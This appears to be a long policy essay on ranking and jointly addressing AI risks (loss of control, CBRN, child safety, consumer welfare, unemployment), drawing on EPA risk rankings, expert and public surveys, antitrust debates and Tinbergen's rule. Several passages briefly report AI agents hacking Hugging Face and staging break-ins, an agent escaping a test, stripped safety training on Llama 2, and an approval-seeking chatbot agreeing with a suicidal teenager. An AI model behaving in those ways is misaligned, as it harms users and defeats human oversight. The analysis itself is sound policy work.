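In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare 31 environmental problems, from pesticide residues on food to global warming. No federal agency had done this before. The EPA published their rankings in *Unfinished Business* (1987), probably the best precedent for an official ranking of AI's problems.

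### Four lists instead of one

Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, reports that the project's participants split into four groups, one each for cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as haze and damaged materials. Over about nine months, each group gathered what the agency already knew and ranked the problems by the harm that remained under existing controls. The groups ignored how hard each risk would be to reduce and what society gained from the activities that caused it.

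The EPA never combined the four lists. It had a common measure for cancer, but nobody had agreed on a unit for ecological quality, or on how much of it to give up for better health. Morgenstern asks whether people care more about a low risk of birth defects in future generations or about more stomach illness now, and admits that the agency didn't know. To make a single list, the EPA would have had to answer such questions, and its answers would have affected the ranking, because no problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four.

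| Problem | Harm to health | Ecosystems and welfare | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Global warming | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Abandoned hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | Medium or low | High | High |

The agency's effort matched the polls better than it matched its own experts' rankings. This isn't always a mistake, since a risk can look small because the agency has worked hard on it and would grow again if the work stopped, as with industrial discharges into rivers. But Morgenstern thought waste sites posed fairly low risks even though the agency had not worked on them for long.

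The experts' rankings also depended heavily on judgement. The EPA's cancer group ranked radon in homes, estimated to cause 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year, joint first with workers' exposure to chemicals, estimated to cause about 250 cases. It ranked them together because the estimate for workers covered only four substances, while workers might encounter more than 20,000. Several members worried that numbered ranks would suggest more accuracy than the data allowed, so the group also sorted the problems into five broad categories. It warned readers not to treat the list as a set of priorities for regulation.

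Konisky (2001), in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, notes that the report did not immediately change public opinion or how the EPA divided its resources. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributed part of the problem to a dozen or so statutes, each with its own standards, that left the EPA little freedom to move effort towards larger risks. The method spread anyway, and by 2001 all ten EPA regional offices and more than thirty states and municipalities had completed their own rankings. Many of them merged their separate lists into one, but found it difficult because the harms had no common measure.

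The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990) praised the project but criticised its list of problems. The list followed the agency's laws and programmes, so the EPA compared pollutants with sources of pollution, such as mining waste, and with groups of victims, such as workers. The five AI problems are mixed in the same way. Superalignment is a technical problem, CBRN risk is a kind of misuse, children are a group of victims, and mass unemployment is an outcome. If training that rewards approval leads a chatbot to agree with a suicidal teenager, and the teenager dies, the death could count under alignment or child safety, and that choice would affect how both rank.

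### What AI experts rank highest

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to rank AI risks. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers.

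Assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, the experts expected the most severe harm over the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. When they assumed practical countermeasures instead, five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment.

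Loss of control (which falls partly under dangerous capabilities), CBRN risk and mass unemployment therefore all rank as serious. It is harder to say how serious the experts consider harm to children, because it has no entry of its own in the catalogue and falls under several others, such as toxic content and overreliance on AI.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers tie on average severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe (95% interval 16.9 to 26.4) and competition 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6), though the intervals overlap.

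A bigger difficulty is how catastrophe was defined. A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. At the US Department of Transportation's value per life, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, 142 times the financial threshold. Ten million people out of work for a year, at a cost of $600 billion, would exceed the financial threshold sixfold, but hardly anyone would think that as bad as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. The low financial threshold probably moves unemployment up the ranking.

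It may also explain why the probabilities are so high. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. They aren't independent, and some overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Even so, either the experts expect something terrible quite soon or many of them were thinking of the $100 billion when they answered.

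The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks into its three categories without ranking them. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, names three areas as the most pressing in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026): misuse and crime, the integrity of information, and failures in critical systems such as healthcare and energy. The report treats effects on employment and education as slower and cumulative. It adds that catastrophic risks, including loss of control, could be the most severe, but that the conditions that would trigger them are poorly understood.

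This is less useful to an official than it seems, because "misuse" covers both phone scams and help with weapons. To address this, the World Internet Conference report sorts situations within each area by how urgent they are and how bad they could get. It recommends a rapid response to frequent but localised harms, long-term monitoring of slow and widespread ones, and testing before release where the harm would be fast and hard to reverse. It sets no numerical thresholds.

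The two studies can both be right, because the Delphi study covers harm up to 2030 and the conference's report is mostly about current pressures. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the report and also co-wrote the Delphi study. The report relies partly on a count of AI incidents and hazards in the media, which rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025 and passed the 2025 total in the first eight months of 2026. Such a count will include a fake video of a politician more readily than a graduate's failure to find work.

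### How the question changes the public's order

Job loss ranks much higher among the public's worries than among the experts'. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts about the same set of worries. Among the public, 56% were extremely or very concerned about job loss, compared with 25% of the experts. In both groups, 55% were that concerned about biased decisions.

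In August 2025, 71% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, and about two thirds worried that people would give up human relationships for AI companions. The gap between that 71% and Pew's 56% a year earlier doesn't show that fear for jobs rose, because Pew's figure leaves out people who were only somewhat concerned, while the Reuters/Ipsos figure includes them.

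According to Konisky, experts and the public disagree about risks because experts tend to rank health risks by expected deaths and illness, while the public also considers whether anyone can control a risk and how well science understands it. Neither approach is simply mistaken. An official who rates loss of control over AI above car accidents because nobody could reverse it is using one of the public's criteria.

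In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked 4,800 Americans to rate existential risks, such as AI threatening humanity's survival, and immediate risks, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People rated existential risks well below immediate ones when asked what AI is capable of causing or what is likely to happen within ten years, but rated the two about the same when asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened.

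A pollster can therefore rank existential risks below other AI risks or level with them by choosing the question. The tie on impact is a little odd, since extinction would presumably end bias and unemployment too. It may be partly due to the scale, which stopped at 10, so someone who gave biased decisions an 8 had only two points left for the end of humanity. An official can't get the weights they need from ratings like these.

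Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, whereas warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a reason to talk more about present harms.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

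Many critics in 2023 thought that concern about extinction was drawing attention away from AI's present harms. That May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In June, the journal *Nature* responded with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes the editorial, cites a Washington Post article from a week later in which critics accused people worried about AI of obsessing over one catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords also called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

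In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. Talk of extinction attracts a lot of attention.
2. Attention is limited, so what goes to extinction comes from something else.
3. What loses out is the harm that AI already does.

Some versions add that talk of extinction makes AI look more powerful, which attracts investment and gives technology executives a bigger role in the debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts this. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the alarm. Even if talk of extinction did increase investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone paid less attention to current harms. But the paper concedes that abstract talk about future systems could distract people if it also plays down today's harms, and that executives could distract them by fighting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

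Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on the public in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 participants. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third the 4,800 Americans who gave the ratings above. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the headlines consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the New York Times.

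As expected, the headlines about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If attention to existential risks distracted individuals from immediate harms, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
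|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only one of the six effects points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This result just missed the usual standard of significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. A rough 95% interval for the third experiment, calculated from the published p-value, is about −0.2 to +0.4, so a small drop remains possible but a drop of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with the data. Of the six effects, only the increase in the first experiment, which is the opposite of distraction, clearly met the adjusted standard.

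Participants also read the headlines only once and gave their ratings in the same session, while the critics were worried about years of coverage. Nor did the ratings make people choose between risks, since someone could give every risk a 9. Hoes is suitably careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

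### Hearings, budgets and staff

A legislature has limited time, so it can't give every problem high priority. The critics of 2023 were at least as concerned with what governments, funders and newspapers do as with what the public feels. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, accepting that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but listing agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

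Whether institutions face a trade-off depends on whether the total attention they give AI is fixed. Suppose a legislature holds 20 hearings a year on AI, none of them about extinction, and then starts devoting five a year to it. If the total stays at 20, the other problems lose five hearings. If alarm about extinction makes AI a bigger topic and the total rises to 27, they gain two. Both outcomes seem possible, and some resources may be easier to expand than others. Newspapers can publish more about AI within a week, but training someone to test frontier models takes years. If an agency has only a few testers and moves them all to bioweapons, nobody is left to test how chatbots respond to teenagers.

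The EPA's effort followed the polls, which gives some reason to think that public concern influences institutions too. If AI agencies behave similarly, and if talk of extinction doesn't reduce concern about present harms, those harms should keep much of their place on the agenda. But people may instead have worried about waste sites because the government was visibly cleaning them up. The EPA's experience is also weak evidence about research grants, which most voters never hear about.

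In the autumn of 2026, attention to rogue AI agents doesn't seem to have distracted from child safety. Eight states sued OpenAI over harm to teenagers two weeks after the Federal Trade Commission confirmed the investigation that followed break-ins by AI agents. There might have been more such suits without the break-ins, but the break-ins evidently didn't prevent these. A proper test would compare hearings, grants and enforcement cases on each problem before and after surges in talk of extinction, such as the one in May 2023. It would also have to separate the effect of that talk from the effect of ChatGPT.

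### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

Different camps may not have to compete for attention, even where it is scarce. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) discussed the split between scholars who focus on AI's near-term harms and those who focus on long-term dangers. They warned that policymakers might come to see a divided field as a set of interest groups. They proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on a particular measure without having to agree on the reasons for it.

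Stix and Maas think such agreements suit cases where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. In AI policy, they suggest caution in publishing research that others could misuse. One person may support this caution to prevent crime, and another because they think open development of much more advanced systems could be dangerous. Stix and Maas make similar suggestions for military AI, disinformation and protection from manipulation.

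This is close to looking for measures that score zero or higher on everyone's ranking, except that people don't have to score the measures, only to want the same one, for whatever reason. The experts and the public Pew surveyed could therefore support the same reporting rule even though they disagree about jobs.

Stix and Maas also see three ways the agreement can go wrong. It can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. And people may agree only on something too vague to commit them to anything, such as responsible development.

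A US coalition showed in 2025 how well this can work when the aim is to stop something. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Child safety groups, musicians, state attorneys general from both parties and people worried about catastrophic risk all opposed the ban, though they wanted to save different laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who cared mostly about children and musicians, briefly accepted a compromise with exemptions for both. This would have left the other opponents to fight alone, the kind of breakdown Stix and Maas had in mind. She then withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

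Agreeing on what to build is harder. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Its reasons included engineered pandemics, the manipulation of children and mass unemployment, so people with very different priorities could sign it. But it left the choice of red lines to governments, and with less than a month to go they have not reached an agreement. The World Internet Conference report lists self-replication, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help with weapons as the things red-line initiatives aim to prevent. Unemployment is not on the list, perhaps because it is hard to say which single act by an AI system would cross that line.

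## When does a measure against one problem worsen or ease another?

The case for settling the five problems together relied partly on a toy example in which two committees' measures combine to leave everyone worse off. Real measures may not combine that way. Five measures that companies and governments argued over in 2025 and 2026 are a useful test, but a biased one, because people argue most about measures that hurt someone.

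### Slowing down AI that builds AI

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that by September 2026, AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those that hacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that alignment researchers need to study, but that an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

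His follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a federal law that would include a speed limit on AI improving AI. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference between the two waits as a sign of investor pressure.

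A wait like this delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose the previous model makes research *a* times as fast as people working alone, and the new one would make it *b* times as fast. If the next generation takes longer to build than the wait lasts, a wait of T days delays it by

T × (1 − a/b)

days. With *a* at 2 and *b* at 3, a 14-day wait delays the next model by less than 5 days, and a 90-day wait by 30. If *b* were 20, the 90-day wait would cost 81 days. So the rule has the most effect when a new model would speed up research the most, which is when a speed limit is most useful.

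Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost laughably inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach the level he worries about. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 360 to 540. Only the longer waits come close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

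It is hard to tell how much the time would improve safety. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. There was plenty to do, but the number of fixes doesn't measure how dangerous the issues were.

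Users would have the new model during the wait, but they would get its successor later. A 30-day delay would cost them $500 million per generation, by the figures in the earlier illustration. Delays to medical research can also cause deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A much longer halt might also protect jobs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. Their main aim is to prevent an AI takeover, but they say a halt would also be effective against mass unemployment, so people who don't fear a takeover might support it too.

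Whether they are right about jobs depends on what is limiting automation. If today's models can't do most office work, freezing their abilities would save those jobs. If the models can do it and employers are just slow to adopt them, job losses would continue during the halt, because the agreement would let people keep using existing AI. The small average effects on employment so far fit both explanations. A halt would also impose costs on industry and financial markets, as Scher and colleagues admit, and AI investment currently supports some manufacturing jobs.

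Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, guesses that bioweapons and unemployment strengthen the overall case for restraint. He also warns that progress can build up during a slowdown and then hit a society that hasn't adapted. For workers, a halt that ended abruptly could be worse than steady progress.

A slowdown can even increase the risk of losing control of AI if a less careful rival keeps going. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk if the competitor is already rushing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the competitor is waiting. Each side may be willing to wait as long as it expects the other to. Scher and colleagues estimate that, without an agreement to wait, the nearest Chinese company might catch up after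 only about six months of an American pause.

### Careful rivals or a cartel?

Companies face the same problem as countries. Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), says a six-week delay is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Slowing down together would hurt each company less, but it might be illegal.

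US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of cooperation that might reduce catastrophic risk, such as testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. A joint pause is especially open to legal challenge, because rivals who agree to release fewer products, or to release them later, are restricting output, much like oil producers who agree to pump less. Even sharing information can be a problem if it reveals a competitor's plans.

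On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down on 12 September, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's essay within hours. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

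The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Rivals can praise the same essay on the same day without having agreed to anything, and US courts don't accept similar behaviour alone as proof.

If there was an agreement, though, safety may be no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An antitrust judge may therefore be unable to weigh safety against consumer welfare, even if everyone involved wants that.

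Amodei had anticipated some of this and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. Senators had sought a narrow exemption earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration has been hostile. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes the chair's doubts about companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the exemption companies sought as broad.

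This suspicion has a precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting the charge. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption for AI but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The Chamber is a business lobby and published a selection of anonymous answers, so this isn't a representative survey of the profession. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

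Competition might make AI safer. Europe's top antitrust enforcer takes that view in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Amodei partly agrees, but he thinks commercial competition also pushes companies to cut corners. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The evidence on both sides is mostly anecdotal.

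Most of the legal conflict would disappear if the government set the pace. Companies that obey the same statutory waiting period haven't made an agreement with each other, and US law lets competitors lobby for such a statute together. The subscribers who are suing don't object to that. But consumers would still have to wait longer for better models.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer can't screen what people do with it or take it back. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

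Limits on publishing weights could therefore reduce CBRN risk. The size of the reduction depends on uplift, which is how much the models add to what people could already do. The laboratory trial with novices did not clearly detect uplift, even though its mid-2025 models lacked the usual safety filters. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that most studies of misuse didn't show how much uplift open models provide.

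The evidence is stronger for sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images online, reported in 2023 that offenders were making them offline with open image models. New limits on open models would not delete the models offenders already have, but could keep better tools from them.

In July 2026, amid talk in Washington of banning open models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging the government not to restrict them. The Internet Governance Project (2026) reports that more than 100 companies signed it, including Google, Microsoft and IBM. They argued that American leadership in technology depends on an open ecosystem. Many had money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run their own models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign.

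Consumers could lose a lot from a ban on open models. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue (2025) found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average and performed only modestly better. They estimated that users worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models wherever these were cheaper and at least as good. The real savings are probably smaller, because users may have reasons to pay more, such as reliability or support. But even people who never use open models benefit if competition from them keeps other prices down.

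An American ban that covered only American developers would also leave Chinese models available, so users would switch to them and misuse would hardly fall. The Internet Governance Project notes that firms were already adopting Zhipu's GLM 5.2 because it was cheap. If the ban covered foreign models too, the government would have to police downloads.

It is unclear whether a ban on open models would raise or lower the risk of loss of control. Nobody can shut down every copy of a dangerous open model, but outside researchers rely on open models to study how AI works and how to align it.

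A technical fix could reduce the conflict. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, with little harm to its other abilities. The model stayed bad at the subject even after they trained it on 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of such text. But it could still use dangerous information given in a prompt, and the experiment used a fairly small model.

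### Checking ages and reading conversations

A company that wants to treat children differently has to check adults' ages too. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as the times of day they use it. Adults mistaken for teenagers can prove their age with a selfie. Altman had conceded in September 2025 that asking adults for identification compromised their privacy, but he considered the trade-off worthwhile.

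Suppose a chatbot has 90 million adult users and 10 million minors, and its system for detecting minors flags 90% of them but also 5% of the adults. The system protects 9 million minors and misses 1 million, while 4.5 million adults have to prove their age or put up with a version made for teenagers. A third of the people it flags are adults. Stricter settings would catch more minors but also inconvenience more adults.

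Age checks meant to protect children can put users' privacy at risk, because the proof of age they collect can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from an outside contractor. Many of those users had sent the images to appeal decisions about their age. An app that proves someone is over 18 without revealing anything else would reduce this risk, and the European Commission published a prototype in 2025.

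Teenagers can also switch to services that don't comply. David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied US states that required age checks on pornography sites. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for a big rival that didn't comply rose by about half. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, rose by about a quarter. Chatbot rules could similarly push teenagers towards companion apps run by small companies, and a teenager with a downloaded model won't face an age check.

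OpenAI can monitor a teenager's chats for signs of self-harm and alert parents whose accounts are linked to the teenager's. This might save some teenagers, but others will confide less if they expect their parents to hear about it, and for some the parents are the problem. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

Adults may hold back too. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after the 2013 revelations about government surveillance. Stored conversations can also reach people the user didn't expect. In 2025 a federal court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

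On the other hand, the same monitoring helps against CBRN risk, since classifiers that detect weapons questions have to scan everyone's messages. Identifying users can also reduce the harm that other safety measures do to consumers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone, the Internet Governance Project reports. The government lifted the ban on 30 June. Identity checks could have let most American users keep their access, though with less privacy.

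### Who can afford the tests?

Tests before release can reveal dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, although some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests. Requiring them may also protect big companies from small ones. If a full set of tests costs $10 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but costs ten times as much as a start-up's $1 million run. A leading company might gladly pay that if the requirement keeps challengers out. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company whose chief executive wants to pace the AI race is currently winning it.

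There is no good study of how testing requirements affect competition in AI. The closest evidence is from the European privacy law that took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites soon cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Websites seem to have dropped smaller suppliers first, though the number of suppliers they used had recovered by the end of the year. But in frontier AI, the cost of computing power already keeps out almost everyone who would struggle to pay for tests.

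Lawmakers can limit the damage by exempting small developers. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly calls for fewer hurdles for smaller companies that don't work at the frontier. A law's breadth also matters. The Chamber of Commerce told New York's city council in October that the council's proposed definitions could cover routine customer service software (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The Chamber represents companies that would have to comply, but its concern is a fair reason to draft narrowly.

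Exempting small companies to protect competition could leave teenagers who use those companies' companion apps unprotected. A fixed size limit also becomes less effective over time, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same computing power.

A federal testing law that also displaced state laws could reduce the risk of loss of control while removing protections for children. Amodei would let states go further in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm even when they obey the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him about frontier safety but sees room for federal law to displace state rules on what he considers more ordinary matters, including child safety.

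### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Some measures help with several problems at once. A duty to report serious incidents could cover an agent that breaks out of a test, an attempt to get help with a weapon, a teenager's death and a large fraud. Aviation has a good model in the confidential system NASA has run since 1976, through which pilots and others report mistakes and near misses. Regulators usually waive penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly.

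Reporting incidents to a government also avoids part of the antitrust problem, since companies don't have to exchange sensitive details directly. But AI companies may search less thoroughly for incidents if their reports can be used as evidence in lawsuits. Reports may also contain private conversations or details of a weakness that others could exploit. Incident reporting doesn't help with unemployment, because there is no incident to report when a company hires fewer graduates.

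Whistleblowers can reveal what companies leave out of their reports. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. Legal protection would reduce such pressure, but most existing whistleblower laws focus on lawbreaking, and much of what worries AI researchers isn't illegal. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter in June 2024.

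Rewards seem to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. In healthcare, where federal law often offers whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Tomkowitz's testimony lists such rewards among provisions that would create litigation risk. Rewards are partly meant to create that risk, but they could also attract weak claims, which would be hardest for small firms to fight.

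### How often do the measures conflict?

The likely effects in the table below are judgements. They assume an industry-wide slowdown of about a year, and cooperation on safety tests, methods and incidents but not on the pace of development. Privacy counts as part of consumer welfare.

| Measure | Loss of control | CBRN risk | Child safety | Consumer welfare | Mass unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
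| Slower development | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Harms | Unknown |
| Cooperation on safety | Helps | Helps | Helps | Unknown | Little effect |
| Limits on open-weight models | Unknown | Helps | Helps | Harms | Unknown |
| Age checks and monitoring | Little effect | Helps | Helps | Harms | Little effect |
| Testing duties | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Unknown | Little effect |

In three of the 25 cells, or 12%, a measure that helps with one problem harms another. If all five unknown effects were harmful, the share would rise to 32%. This count doesn't measure how large each effect is, so one severe conflict could matter more than all the helpful effects combined.

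All three conflicts in the table are with consumer welfare. Officials who deal with AI safety, weapons or children therefore have good reason to consult those who protect consumers, but much less reason, judging by the table, to settle all five problems together. Protecting consumers can also worsen other problems. If antitrust enforcement meant to protect subscribers stopped a joint slowdown that would have prevented a loss of control, it would harm everyone, including those subscribers.

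## Can a single framework cover all five?

People who call for a single AI framework may mean one statute, one regulator, or one shared process for assessing risk. A government can have any of these without the other two, so each needs its own answer. All three answers depend on how many separate measures the five problems require. In economics, the Tinbergen rule states that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has independent targets.

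### Tinbergen's rule

Economists usually take government policy as given and work out what it does to prices and jobs. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, turned this round. He took the desired prices and jobs as given and treated the policy settings as the unknowns. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011), in *The theory of economic policy*, set out the rule that came from this work. A government can reach its targets if it has at least as many instruments as targets and the instruments are linearly independent, meaning that no instrument merely duplicates what the others can do. In symbols,

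y = Bx

Here x lists how strongly the government applies each instrument, and y lists how much each harm falls. B is a matrix of effects, with a row for each problem and a column for each instrument. The government can reach any combination of outcomes only if B has full row rank, which means no row is a weighted sum of the others. With five rows, B can't have full row rank unless it has at least five columns, so five problems need at least five instruments.

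A smaller example has three problems and four possible instruments.

| Fall in harm per unit (illustration) | Release licence | Audit duty | Product design rules | Wage insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm to children | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Mass unemployment | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose an official wants to cut these harms by 6, 5 and 10 points. The official has three instruments, a release licence, an audit duty and wage insurance, but they can't meet all three targets because the audit duty has exactly half the licence's effect on each harm. Adding it is the same as using more of the licence. However the official combines the three instruments, harm to children falls by only a sixth as much as loss of control. If product design rules replace the audit duty, the official can meet all three targets with one unit of the licence, one of the design rules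 and 1.98 of wage insurance.

The licence barely affects unemployment because the regulator would refuse only dangerous models, and a model that safely does a bookkeeper's work would pass. To get all 10 points from the licence, the official would have to apply it 100 times as strongly, which would presumably mean blocking almost every model.

An official with too few instruments has to compromise. Acocella and colleagues describe Henri Theil's solution, which is to minimise a loss function defined on the targets. This resembles the weighted sum of harms that Lindblom's official had to minimise, and it needs the same weights. Officials with enough instruments therefore have less weighing to do. For example, a government that can afford both child protection and wage insurance doesn't have to weigh children's safety against jobs.

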